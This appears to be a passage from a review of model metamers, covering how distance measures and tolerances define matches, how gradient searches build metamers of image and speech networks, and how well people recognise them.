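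D(z, z₀) = ‖z − z₀‖ / ‖z₀‖

Here z₀ holds the activations for the reference input, z those for the other input, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Feather and colleagues minimised this quantity to make their metamers, and Huang and colleagues used it for the counting model and for a model that adds three-digit numbers. Whether two inputs match can depend on which one is the reference. With a tolerance of 0.1, an activation of 9 matches a reference of 10, because the difference is 1/10 of the reference, but 10 does not match a reference of 9, because 1/9 is about 0.11.

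*Cosine distance* is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so multiplying either list by a positive number doesn't change it. Neither scaling a list this way nor adding the same number to all its values changes the Pearson correlation, and Spearman correlation depends only on the values' rank order. The table compares three sets of activations with a reference of (20, 21, 22). A perfect match gives a distance of 0 or a correlation of 1.

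| Activations | Relative Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 42, 44) | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (22, 21, 20) | 0.08 | 0.003 | −1 | −1 |
| (20, 21, 40) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, only the second row matches by Euclidean distance, but all three match by cosine distance. The second row fails on both correlations because the order of its activations is reversed. Doubling every activation does not change the cosine distance or either correlation, although it could well change what the next stage computes. Feather and colleagues guarded against such disagreements by requiring a good match on Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the size of the activations with the size of the error.

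Another approach is to measure error relative to the usual distance between unrelated inputs. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) did this in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, for models that predict a person's brain activity from an image. They computed each model's predicted responses to 100 reference images and used the mean squared distance between responses to different images as the unit of error. An error of 0 means identical responses, and an error of 1 means that the metamer is as far from its target as one unrelated image typically is from another. In the example above, if unrelated inputs typically differ by about 2.8, the second row of the table has an error of 1, even though it is a close match by Euclidean distance.

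Ono and colleagues used this scale only to evaluate finished metamers. They made the metamers by minimising the squared error divided by the squared size of the target's responses. The median final value was between 0.00004 and 0.00018, depending on the condition, which corresponds to a distance of roughly 1 per cent of the responses' size. Squared errors look much smaller than distances, so anyone comparing studies has to check which measure each study reports.

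Scaling by the typical gap can also magnify differences that the network never uses. In the addition model, Huang and colleagues examined the activations at the plus sign, where the model has processed only the first number. The nearest neighbours of 982 were numbers such as 985 and 986, which suggests that the activations encode the first two digits. But the relative distance between the activations for any two inputs was at most 0.0184, so a tolerance of 0.1 counts every input as a match. Counting them all as matches was the better choice here, because the model's output hardly changed when they replaced the activations with their average.

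All these measures also depend on the arbitrary scale of each unit's activations. Multiplying one ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but that unit then counts ten times as much in a Euclidean distance. Koenderink and colleagues' objection to measuring distances between spectra applies here too, since the result depends on the choice of units of measurement. The rescaling does not affect whether two sets of activations are exactly equal. Ono and colleagues reduced the problem in their evaluations by standardising each predicted response before making comparisons. Huang and colleagues list equal treatment of all dimensions among the limitations of their method.

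### The tolerance

For a fixed reference and distance, raising the tolerance ε can only add inputs to the set of matches. Huang and colleagues show how this changes the interpretation of one part of the addition model, with the sum 550 + 737 as the reference. With a tolerance below 0.009, every matching sum had a first number in the 500s and a second in the 700s. Above that, the numbers could also be in the opposite order. With a still larger tolerance, the matches shared only a hundreds digit of 5, in either number. An experimenter could report any of these three patterns as what the activations encode, depending on the tolerance they chose.

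Huang and colleagues argue that such conclusions differ only in how much detail they ignore. That is fair for this example, but they also chose the tolerance ε by varying it until the matching inputs had something coherent in common. Matches found this way can't be independent evidence that the network groups inputs by a concept people recognise. The researchers therefore tested their interpretations separately, by replacing activations inside the model and observing how its output changed.

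To set a standard for a match, Feather and colleagues measured the similarity of activations for random pairs of training examples. They required each metamer to match its reference much more closely than those pairs match each other. This rules out a chance resemblance, but it doesn't show that the remaining difference is too small to affect later stages, which is one reason to check the label as well.

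### Why near matches do not form classes

Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for input A, 0.08 for B and 0.16 for C, and two inputs match if their activations differ by no more than 0.1. A matches B, and B matches C, but A does not match C. Matching within a tolerance is therefore not transitive, so it does not sort inputs into equivalence classes. B would have to share a class with both A and C, which can't share one with each other. The same problem occurs with a smaller tolerance, such as 0.05, if the activations are 0, 0.04 and 0.08.

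Human judgements have the same defect if people fail to notice small enough differences. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave the example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Given 401 cups, starting with one cube and each containing a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, this person can't tell neighbouring cups apart and so has no preference between them, but does prefer the first cup to the last. Luce called such preferences semiorders. In the simplest kind, each item has a value, and a person prefers one item to another only if their values differ by more than a threshold, the *just noticeable difference*.

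*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* connects this to Weber's law of 1834, which suggests that the just noticeable difference grows in proportion to the stimulus. Dividing a distance by the size of the reference's activations has a similar effect because it allows larger errors for larger activations.

The classes of matching lights are thus exact in the cone model, where a match means equal cone responses, but only approximate for observers with limited discrimination. Morgan and colleagues explain that to show that two lights are metamers, an experimenter has to show that an observer who tries to tell them apart performs at chance. In practice this means "not significantly better than chance", so the result also depends on the number of trials.

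Not everyone accepts that human matching is intransitive. Dzhafarov and Perry had people adjust one stimulus until it appeared the same as another, and found no chains in which each stimulus matched the next but the first and last did not match. But people chose a single best match in this procedure, whereas a discrimination threshold allows a range of matches, so the result does not remove the difficulty for thresholds. Philosophers also disagree. *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001) argues that looking the same must be transitive, because if two things look the same, the way they look is the same. *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability* partly defends the traditional view that it is not transitive.

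For networks, one remedy is to count two inputs as a match only if they produce exactly equal responses. This restores the equivalence classes, but it may leave an input with few or no metamers, and a search that stops when the error is small does not establish exact equality.

Another option is to group the activations into clusters. The simplest way is to cut the range into cells, for example from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2. Then A and B share a cell and C is in the next. But 0.099 and 0.101 fall into different cells, although they are much closer together than A and B. Joining all inputs that are connected by a chain of matches avoids such arbitrary borders, but it puts every possible image into a single class. This happens because any image can be faded gradually into any other, and the activations of a continuous network change gradually too. If the steps are small enough, each image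 matches the next.

Most experimenters instead use a separate neighbourhood around each reference. Huang and colleagues define the *ε-preimage* of a reference as all inputs whose activations lie within ε of the reference's. These sets can overlap, and two members of the same set need not match each other. For example, activations of −0.08 and 0.08 both match a reference of 0 when ε is 0.1, but they differ by 0.16. This does no harm if the experiment only compares each metamer with its reference, but it would matter if someone treated two metamers of one photograph as metamers of each other.

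### What should people judge?

Many network studies include human observers, but the experimenter sets the criterion for which inputs match for the network. The observers see or hear inputs that already meet this criterion. The experimenter can ask them whether a metamer looks the same as its reference, as in colour matching, or whether it belongs to the same category.

Feather and colleagues used human category judgements to test for a match. Participants assigned images to one of 16 classes, or picked the word they heard from a list of 793. Feather and colleagues argue that the classical test, which asks whether people can tell two inputs apart, is "likely to be too sensitive". A person can use any visible difference to tell two images apart, such as the position of a leaf in the background, but a network trained only to name objects need not preserve that detail. The network could reproduce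 everything in human vision that matters for naming objects and still fail the classical test. If it reproduces the human invariances for that task, however, its metamers should be indistinguishable to whatever parts of the human visual system produce the category judgement, and people should put them in the same category as the reference image.

One objection is that this standard is lax, since a metamer of a photograph of a cat could show a different cat in a different pose and still pass. A participant guessing at random would be right once in 16 trials with the images, but only once in 793 with the words. Category judgements also lack the simple logic of colour matches. Brindley put judgements of whether two stimuli are distinguishable in Class A, and everything else, including judgements of how two visibly different stimuli are alike, in Class B. He had no rigorous general linking hypothesis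 for Class B.

Teller's propositions help show how much the objection weakens Feather and colleagues' argument, which is a version of Identity restricted to the parts of the visual system that produce the category judgement. The contrapositive is just as secure. If people reliably put a metamer and its reference in different categories, those parts must respond to them differently, and the network is insensitive to a difference that matters to human recognition. Such a metamer would also fail the classical test, because people who put the two in different categories can tell them apart. A pass is weaker evidence, since inferring equal responses from equal categories relies on the converse of Identity. Feather and colleagues accept this, and describe passing as a necessary condition for a model to replicate human invariances. Because the test is lax, a network's failure counts more heavily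 against it than failing a stricter test would, while a pass counts for less. The stricter test would be the right one for a model meant to explain everything a person can see, and not only how people name objects.

A person's answer also depends on more than perception. Morgan and colleagues asked observers whether the middle one of three blobs lay above or below the line through the other two. When observers answered "up" whenever they were unsure, the measured point of apparent alignment shifted, but their judgements remained just as precise. Someone who has to name an object in an image that looks like noise will also have to guess, and a habit of guessing "dog" would raise the score for metamers of dogs.

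### Could the network's output be the judge?

A classifier's label seems to be the closest equivalent to an observer's report. Matching inputs by label needs no tolerance and is transitive, so it produces equivalence classes, but they are very coarse. A two-class classifier gives the same label to inputs with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for "cat", but different labels to inputs with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. All correctly classified cats would be metamers of one another, so we would learn little from these matches beyond the classifier's accuracy.

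Requiring equal probabilities for every class is stricter, but it still allows the scores to differ. Most classifiers compute the probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In practice the experimenter would also need a tolerance for the probabilities, and matching would again not be transitive.

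A model that accepts two images and a question can answer "same" or "different", which is closer to what an observer does. But in many such models the activations for the second image depend on the first, so the answer may change with the order of the images. It may also change with the wording of the question, and a model can favour one answer, as an unsure observer can. A fairer test would have a correct answer. For example, the experimenter could show three images, two of them identical, ask which is the odd one out, and vary the order. If the model picks the odd one reliably, every stage on which the answer depends must have preserved the difference between the images. If it performs at chance, the difference may have been lost, or it may remain in the activations without affecting the answer. The experimenter can investigate this by comparing the network's activations stage by stage,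 which is usually impossible with a human observer, but the comparison again requires choosing a distance and a tolerance.

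## How are a network's metamers made and checked?

Once an experimenter has chosen a stage and a distance, they make a metamer by searching for an input whose activations are close enough to the reference's. There are far too many possible images to try at random, but with access to the network's weights, the experimenter can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the activations and adjust the input step by step to bring them closer to the reference's.

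### The search

Feather and colleagues used this procedure for both images and sounds:

1. Run the reference input through the network and record its activations A at the chosen stage.
2. Start with an input x that consists of random noise.
3. Run x through the network, record its activations A′ at the same stage, and compute the distance ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Compute the gradient g of this distance with respect to the input. For an image, g has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the distance grows as that value rises.
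5. Move x a short way in the opposite direction and go back to step 3.

Training a network involves the same kind of calculation, but there the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The update in step 5 is

x ← x − s g/‖g‖, with s ≤ η

where s is the length of the step and η is the maximum length allowed. The maximum starts at 1 and halves after every 3,000 steps. The search stops after 24,000 steps, by which time η is 1/128.

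For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a step of length 1 changes a typical value by about 0.0026, less than one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. But 24,000 steps, each at its maximum length, would cover about fifteen times the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. The early steps can so move the input almost anywhere, and the later, smaller ones refine the match.

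A perfect match always exists, because the reference itself has a distance of zero. If a search ends with a poor match, the search has failed, and the result is no evidence of how many metamers there are. Gradient descent can fail this way when it reaches an input from which every small step increases the distance, even though much better inputs lie further away.

ReLU units cause a more specific problem, which the two-unit stage from earlier illustrates:

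h = (ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), ReLU(x₁ − x₂))

Suppose the reference is (1, 0), with activations (0, 1), and the search starts at (−0.1, 0.1). Both units are silent there and stay silent after any very small change, so the gradient is zero and the search can't move. Feather and colleagues found that noise left many units silent in real networks too. They therefore calculated the gradient as if the ReLU at the matched stage had a slope of 1 everywhere, and left the ReLUs at other stages unchanged. In the example, the second unit's activation is too low by 1, so the altered gradient moves the input in the direction (1, −1). The input reaches (0.5, −0.5), which is a metamer of (1, 0).

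### Checking the match

Of their three measures of a match, Feather and colleagues expressed the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(‖A‖² / ‖A − A′‖²)

This measure is the distance from step 3 expressed in decibels. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to 20 decibels and a distance of 0.01 to 40. The other two measures, the Pearson and Spearman correlations, are a more independent check because the search does not maximise them directly.

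They compared each metamer with a million random pairs of natural images or sounds, and kept it only if it fell outside the range for those pairs on all three measures. The standard therefore depends on the stage. Suppose that the Spearman correlation for random pairs never exceeds 0.7 at one stage but reaches 0.95 at another. A metamer with a correlation of 0.9 would pass on this measure at the first stage but fail at the second, where unrelated images can match just as well.

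The network also had to give the metamer and its reference the same label, out of 16 for images and 794 for sounds. Very few metamers that passed the comparison with random pairs failed this test, and Feather and colleagues suggest that future studies could omit the test. Among the metamers they kept, small differences in the quality of the match did not predict how well people recognised them.

In a network with residual connections, the match has to be at a point where the branches meet, because two inputs can match on one branch and still give different outputs when the branches are added. Suppose that a block takes a number x and outputs x + ReLU(x). The inputs −1 and −2 both give zero on the ReLU branch, but the block outputs −1 and −2.

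Ono and colleagues used a shorter search, with 800 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each pixel. They kept poor matches and reported the size of the errors. The worst squared error was 0.02, a distance of about 14 per cent of the size of the target's responses, compared with roughly 1 per cent for a typical metamer. They acknowledge that a fixed number of steps does not guarantee equally good matches for all their models. Some of the differences they found between models may therefore reflect how hard it was to find a good match for each model.

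### Searches that favour natural-looking images

The method is older than the term "model metamer". Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of an image could be reconstructed from a network's activations. They cite similar algorithms for inverting networks going back to a 1986 paper by R. J. Williams. What they added was a *prior*, a part of the objective that favours images with some of the statistical properties of photographs. They started from noise and minimised

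‖A − A′‖² / ‖A‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x)

Here R₁ is the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values after subtracting the average image, and it keeps the values from becoming extreme. R₂ is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a version of *total variation*. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts.

For a row of four pixels, the values (0, 1, 0, 1) give an R₂ of 3, a sharp edge (0, 0, 1, 1) gives 1, and a gradual rise (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) gives ⅓. Minimising R₂ therefore removes noise but also blurs edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted the blur because the unsquared version of the term left isolated spikes in the image.

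They tested the method on a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, using 100 photographs from outside its training set. The table gives the average error for three values of the smoothness weight λ₂, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations for different photographs.

| Matched stage | λ₂ = 0.5 | λ₂ = 5 | λ₂ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
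| Third convolution | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| Final scores | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

Strong smoothing made the match much worse at the first convolution, where the activations still depend on fine detail. It had much less effect at the final scores, which means that many smooth images must produce nearly the same scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the smoothing weight for each stage partly by eye, using 0.5 for early stages and 50 for late ones, because they wanted images that people could interpret. The reconstructions from late stages showed recognisable parts of the original objects. With a much smaller weight, the matches were still very accurate, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image".

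Later methods produced clearer pictures by using stronger priors. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) generates the image with a second, untrained network and adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels. This gave much clearer reconstructions from AlexNet than total variation did. Both methods match the same activations, so the extra clarity must come from the prior.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a decoder, a network trained to turn activations back into images. It could recover colours and rough outlines even from the predicted class probabilities. But a decoder also fills in details from what it has learned about photographs. If its training minimises squared pixel error, its output will tend towards the average of all the images that fit the activations, and that average need not be a metamer. In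 the two-stage example, (3, 1) and (1, 5) both scored 4, but the point halfway between them scored 3. Before using a decoded image as a metamer, an experimenter has to check it by running it through the original network.

### Should a metamer search include a prior?

Metamers might look like noise only because the search left out the prior. Feather and colleagues tested this by adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's two terms to their search on AlexNet. With the strongest smoothing, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first ReLU stage passed the checks, so the team used weaker smoothing at early stages. Because the images also stayed close to plain grey, they tried a second version with initial steps 16 times as large, to give the prior the best chance of helping.

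People recognised the smoothed metamers more often than the ordinary ones, but less often than metamers made without any prior from an adversarially trained AlexNet, and much less often than natural images. Adversarial training means training a network on images altered slightly to mislead it. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) treats this training as a kind of prior. It changes the network, and therefore which inputs are metamers, whereas a smoothness term only changes which of the existing metamers the search is likely to find.

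This is also why Feather and colleagues left priors out of their main experiments. They wanted to know whether a network on its own ignores the same differences as people, and a prior adds information about images that the network may not have. The smoothed metamers also tended to match less well, and it is not obvious which prior to use for sounds.

The argument is sound for that purpose. Recognisable metamers always exist, since the reference is one of them, so we learn little about the network when a strong prior leads the search to one. An unrecognisable metamer that passes the checks shows that the network responds in nearly the same way to two inputs that people see very differently. That metamer would still exist if a prior were added to the search.

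An added term can also make a network look worse. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) describes a term designed to find matching inputs that look wrong to people. With this term, any network appears to share very little invariance with humans. The paper therefore recommends comparing networks without any added term. Even then, the result depends on where the search starts.

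### What the starting point leaves behind

For a linear stage, changes in the null space don't affect the activations, so the gradient never has a component there. The search therefore leaves the starting input's null-space component unchanged. In Cohen's terms, it returns the fundamental metamer of the reference plus the metameric black of the starting input.

In the four-band eye, for example, a search for a metamer of light x, (5, 2, 6, 3), can start from a flat light, (1, 1, 1, 1). The search ends at about (3.98, 4.03, 4.65, 3.68), which produces the same cone responses as x (12, 17 and 12) but has the same component along the null direction as the flat light.

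In a deep network, the null space changes from one input to the next, so the search can alter parts of the input that it would leave alone in a linear stage. Each small step still makes no change along the null space at the current input. For an image of 150,528 numbers and a matched stage of only 1,000, each step changes the image within a space of at most 1,000 dimensions. This helps explain why a search that starts from noise often ends with an image that still looks like noise.

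It also suggests that a search starting from a photograph could end with something that still looks like that photograph. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They took a source image and a reference image from different classes and changed the source so that its activations came as close as possible to the reference's. They limited the change in each pixel value to 10 on a scale of 255, which is hard to see. They called the results *feature adversaries*. Earlier adversarial images only had to produce a wrong label, whereas these also had to approximate a particular image's activations at an inner stage.

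Sabour and colleagues tried 100 random pairs of images on Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet. They altered one image in each pair, the source, to match its activations at a late stage to those of the other, the reference. The network never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95 cases it gave the reference's label. With other networks the figure was between 97 and 100. The altered image's activations were often closer to the reference's than those of any other image in the reference's class. Sabour and colleagues found no case in which the reference was visible in the altered image.

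The quality of these matches varies from pair to pair, because the limit on pixel changes may stop the search before the activations agree. In a larger test with over 20,000 pairs and a limit of 5, all but 0.1 per cent ended up at least a fifth closer to the reference than the source had been, which is a lenient standard. Whether a particular feature adversary counts as a metamer depends on the experimenter's tolerance.

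The two starting points have different uses. A feature adversary still looks like its source, so people will clearly see the source in it, and a close match shows that the network merges two things that people keep apart. But the experimenter has searched for exactly this kind of failure. If the search finds no match, one may still exist beyond the limit on pixel changes. Feather and colleagues point out that nothing in their own search pushes metamers to look different from the reference. When a search starts from noise, the experimenter has to test what people see in the result.

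### One member of a large class

Each search returns a single metamer, and some metamers are far more likely to turn up than others. In the two-unit stage, the metamers of (1, 0) form a half-line that ends at (1.5, 0.5) and continues without limit in the other direction. Suppose searches start from random points near (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate, and move each point along (1, −1) until the second unit's activation is right. Nearly all of them end within about 0.1 of (0.5, −0.5), and they would practically never find the reference, (1, 0). Someone who looked only at these results would wrongly think the class was tiny.

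Feather and colleagues started from noise to sample metamers as broadly as possible without favouring any kind of object. But their starting images are all close to mid-grey, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel value, just over a sixth of what it would be if the values were spread evenly between black and white. The researchers accept that the search does not necessarily sample a network's metamers uniformly. This matters more for comparing networks than for showing that a network has unrecognisable metamers.

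A fair draw is hard to define. No uniform distribution exists on an infinite half-line. Limiting pixel values solves that problem, but "uniform" still depends on how one measures distances between images, so changing the units of brightness would change which metamers are typical.

Experimenters try to find a variety of metamers, most simply by repeating the search from different noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this with their prior in place, and from late stages of AlexNet they obtained pictures with several copies of a flamingo, or parts of one, in different positions and at different sizes. The variation shows what the network ignores, but the prior made all the pictures smooth. Li and colleagues spread the results out more deliberately by searching for the corners of a polytope. With a reversible classifier like Jacobsen and colleagues', one can generate exact metamers directly by keeping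 the scores and choosing the ignored numbers freely.

Another approach narrows the class by matching several networks at once. Ono and colleagues did this for groups of up to 15 models by minimising the models' average error. For each target, they started every group from the same noise, so that differences between the groups' metamers could not come from different starting points. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) extends Feather and colleagues' algorithm by improving the match for one network for a number of steps, then moving on to the next. It cycles through the group repeatedly, with smaller and smaller steps. Steps that help one network can spoil the match for another, so it is important to check all the networks again at the end.

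Diffusion models can produce candidate metamers that look like real photographs. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images, and can then generate a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it gradually. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) presents MetamerGen, which uses a latent diffusion model, a type that works on compressed images. People saw a scene followed by a generated one, and judged whether the two were the same or different. Generated scenes that people judged to be the same as the original counted as metamers. Features from every level of visual processing helped predict which scenes would be metamers, but high-level features, which reflect what a scene contains, were the best predictors.

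These are metamers for human observers, and a network might well respond to them differently. A diffusion model could also generate candidate metamers for a network, one from each new sample of noise, but every candidate would still have to pass the checks on its activations. The resulting set would have a new bias, towards the kinds of picture in the diffusion model's training data, and would probably miss the noise-like metamers that an ordinary search finds easily.

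## Do people recognise what a network treats as the same?

People can usually name the object in a metamer made at an early stage of an image classifier, but metamers from late stages tend to look like noise. The experiments that found this followed earlier work on human vision. In that work, researchers built models of what the visual system discards, made images that matched in a model, and asked people whether they could tell the images apart.

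### A model of peripheral vision

People see fine detail only near the centre of gaze. In an experiment published in 2011, Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli tested a model of vision further out. A neuron in the visual cortex responds to one patch of the visual field, its *receptive field*, and these patches are larger further from the centre of gaze. The model's first stage has filters that respond to edges of different orientations and sizes, as neurons do in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Its second stage multiplies pairs of filter responses and averages the products over patches of the image. The averages can show that a patch contains many long vertical edges, for example, but not exactly where the edges are.

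The width of each patch is its distance from the centre of gaze multiplied by a constant, the *scaling*. With a scaling of 0.5, a patch 10 degrees from the centre is 5 degrees wide. A larger scaling makes the model discard more information.

Freeman and Simoncelli started from noise and made images with the same averages as a photograph. Four observers kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and saw two of these images for a fifth of a second each, then a third that was identical to one of them. They had to say which one, so guessing would be right half the time. The *critical scaling* is the largest scaling at which observers still do no better than guessing. At larger scalings, the model discards something that people can see.

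The critical scaling was about 0.48 for the main model and about 0.26 for a simpler model that only averaged V1-like responses. In macaque monkeys, the ratio of a receptive field's width to its distance from the centre of gaze is about 0.21 in V1 and rises in later areas, to about 0.46 in V2 and 0.84 in V4. Freeman and Simoncelli therefore linked the loss of information in their main model to V2. Showing the images for twice as long, or telling observers where to attend, tended to improve their scores but did not significantly change the critical scaling.

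### Which images should people compare?

The observers compared synthetic images only with each other, never with the original photographs. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* that two samples of white noise can have the same average brightness and contrast as a photograph. People will find the samples hard to tell apart but will easily distinguish either from the photograph. A model that recorded only brightness and contrast could therefore pass a test that used only synthetic images.

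Wallis and colleagues ran both comparisons with Freeman and Simoncelli's model. Eight observers saw three images one after another, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out, so guessing would be right one time in three. Ten of the 20 photographs were "scene-like", with faces, text, buildings or long edges. The other ten were "texture-like", with large areas of things such as grass, gravel or fur. The table gives the average critical scaling.

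| Images compared | Scene-like photographs | Texture-like photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic images | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| The original and a synthetic image | 0.22 | 0.36 |

At a scaling of 0.5, every observer could distinguish the originals from the synthetic images. For scene-like photographs, the estimated critical scaling was 0.22, close to the figure for V1 and less than half of what Freeman and Simoncelli had found. Even this may be too high, because observers still performed above chance at 0.25, the smallest scaling that Wallis and colleagues could produce. Each image at that scaling took about 35 hours to compute.

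The search produced worse matches for some of the scene-like photographs, which could have made those metamers easier to spot. But when the researchers left out the four worst, the critical scaling for the remaining scene-like photographs was still only 0.24. In another experiment, they scrambled one circular patch of a photograph. Observers hardly noticed a scrambled patch with a radius of nearly five degrees if it fell on a texture, but they easily detected smaller ones on scene-like parts of the image. If the visual system averaged over patches of a fixed size, as the model does, the content of the image should not matter. Wallis and colleagues suggest that a better model would also need to group edges into surfaces and objects.

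Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, studied two simpler models, one of which averages brightness and the amount of contrast at each orientation and size. Its critical scaling was 0.065 when people compared a synthetic image with the original, and 0.252 when they compared two synthetic images made from noise. The starting images explain part of this gap. When the search started from unrelated photographs instead of noise, critical scaling fell to 0.114 for two synthetic images but hardly changed for comparisons with the original, at 0.068. The finished images kept traces of the starting photographs, which the observer could use to tell them apart. Only one person, an author of the study, completed these extra comparisons.

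Unlike Wallis's team, Broderick and colleagues found that the critical scaling was much the same for all their photographs. A photograph's content mattered only above the critical scaling, where people easily spotted metamers of a New York cityscape but did little better than chance with those of a llama. The two studies used different models, so these results do not directly contradict each other. In both studies, a model looked better when people compared two synthetic images than when they compared a synthetic image with the original.

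### Naming objects and words in a network's metamers

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) made metamers of image and speech networks and tested whether people could recognise them. People recognised metamers from early stages but not from the deepest. The 2023 study repeated this with many more networks. Its participants named what they saw or heard rather than judging whether two inputs were identical.

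For the image test, Feather and colleagues chose 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, bicycles and clocks.

 

Each participant saw each photograph only once, either in its natural form or as a metamer from one stage of one network, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen the original. An image appeared for 0.3 seconds, followed by 0.3 seconds of noise, and the participant then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people were right about 89 per cent of the time with natural images, and the online participants did at least as well.

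Twenty-two people took part in the main experiment, which covered five standard classifiers, and 21 took part in a second, which covered five networks trained on larger datasets. All had first passed a short trial run that included some metamers. If anything, this screening should have favoured people who are good at recognising metamers.

For all ten networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell from the early stages to the late ones, where it was close to chance. The fall was specific to people, as the networks recognised their own metamers as well as they recognised the natural images. This was expected, because Feather's team had discarded any metamer that received a different label from its reference. Participants' wrong answers for late-stage metamers showed no reliable pattern, so the metamers did not consistently resemble some other object.

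The speech test used 400 two-second recordings, each with a different word in the middle. Twenty participants typed the word they heard, choosing from a list of 793, so a random guess would be right about 0.13 per cent of the time. In the laboratory, people had identified about 86 per cent of words in natural recordings. Both speech networks began with a fixed stage that imitates the inner ear by splitting sound into frequency bands. One then used the ResNet50 design and the other a simpler network with nine stages. Recognition again dropped sharply for metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise.

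People can recognise early-stage metamers about as well as the reference because the early stages discard little, so the metamers look or sound almost exactly like it. High recognition at these stages therefore does not mean that they discard the same differences as people do. Late-stage metamers are a harder test because they can differ greatly from the reference. If people still put a late-stage metamer in the right category, the network has discarded differences that don't affect how they categorise it. The networks tested had mostly discarded differences that matter to people.

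### Do labels or textures explain the failure?

The standard classifiers learned from photographs with category labels, whereas children learn to see with few labels. A network trained on labels might ignore everything that doesn't help it choose among its categories, so Feather and colleagues tested four *self-supervised* networks, which learn without labels. During training, these networks receive altered versions of the same photograph, such as different crops, and learn to give them similar activations. Three of the four were also trained to give different photographs dissimilar activations.

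Three of these networks, SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL, used the ResNet50 design and were tested in one experiment with 21 participants. The fourth, IPCL, was based on AlexNet and was tested in another experiment with 23. Each experiment also included a classifier of the same design trained with labels. Some self-supervised networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition was still low and approached chance at the final stages.

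Labels are therefore not the only cause. These networks learned to ignore particular changes, such as cropping, that people also ignore when they name an object, but they came to ignore many other changes that people do not.

Another possible explanation is *texture bias*, the tendency of many image classifiers to rely more on texture than people do. They may label a cat-shaped object with elephant skin as an elephant, for example. Researchers can reduce this bias by training a network on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted in different styles so that texture is a poor guide to the category. Feather's team made metamers of a ResNet50 and an AlexNet trained on these images and showed them to 21 people. People recognised them about as poorly as metamers of the ordinarily trained networks, and the change in recognition from stage to stage did not differ significantly between the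 two kinds of training (P = 0.979 for ResNet50 and 0.487 for AlexNet). A network can therefore come to use shape more as people do and still differ from them just as much in what it ignores.

Two classical models of the senses, HMAX for vision and a bank of sound filters for hearing, also produced metamers that people could not recognise, so such metamers are not limited to modern deep networks.

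### Good predictions of brain activity

Neuroscientists often judge a network by how well it predicts brain responses. They fit a weighted sum of one stage's activations to the responses recorded for some images or sounds, then test the prediction on others. When Feather and colleagues ran their first experiment, three of the five image classifiers they tested ranked first, second and fourth on a widely used benchmark of this kind, but the late-stage metamers of these three were still unrecognisable to people.

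The researchers then compared 26 vision networks. For each of four visual areas of the brain, they took the stage of each network that best predicted the area's responses and tested whether its prediction score correlated with how well people recognised its metamers. The correlations were modest for V4 and for the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, and none of the four was significant after correction for multiple tests. Measurement noise could not explain this, since a correlation of up to about 0.92 was possible in the inferior temporal cortex despite the noise.

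The hearing comparison used 17 networks and brain scans of eight people listening to natural sounds. Across the whole auditory cortex, the correlation between how well a network predicted brain responses and how well people recognised its metamers was −0.06. In a region that responds to speech, the correlation was 0.58 (corrected P = 0.08), where the highest that could be expected given the noise in the data was about 0.78.

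These figures do not rule out a relation. The correlation in the speech region is fairly large for so few networks, and the vision networks' brain scores varied little. But a high score does not guarantee recognisable metamers.

Suppose, for example, that a brain area responds to the sum of two features, a + b, while a network records only a. If the two features are always equal in natural images, the network predicts the brain's response to those images perfectly, as 2a, and tests on them would never reveal that it ignores b. An image with the same a but with b set to zero is a metamer of the original for the network, but the brain's response to it is only half as large.

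### How current are these results?

Xu and colleagues list AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014) and ResNet-50 (2015) among the classifiers in the 2023 study. The study also included SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL, all from 2020. The human results therefore apply to an older generation of vision networks, most of which did a single task.

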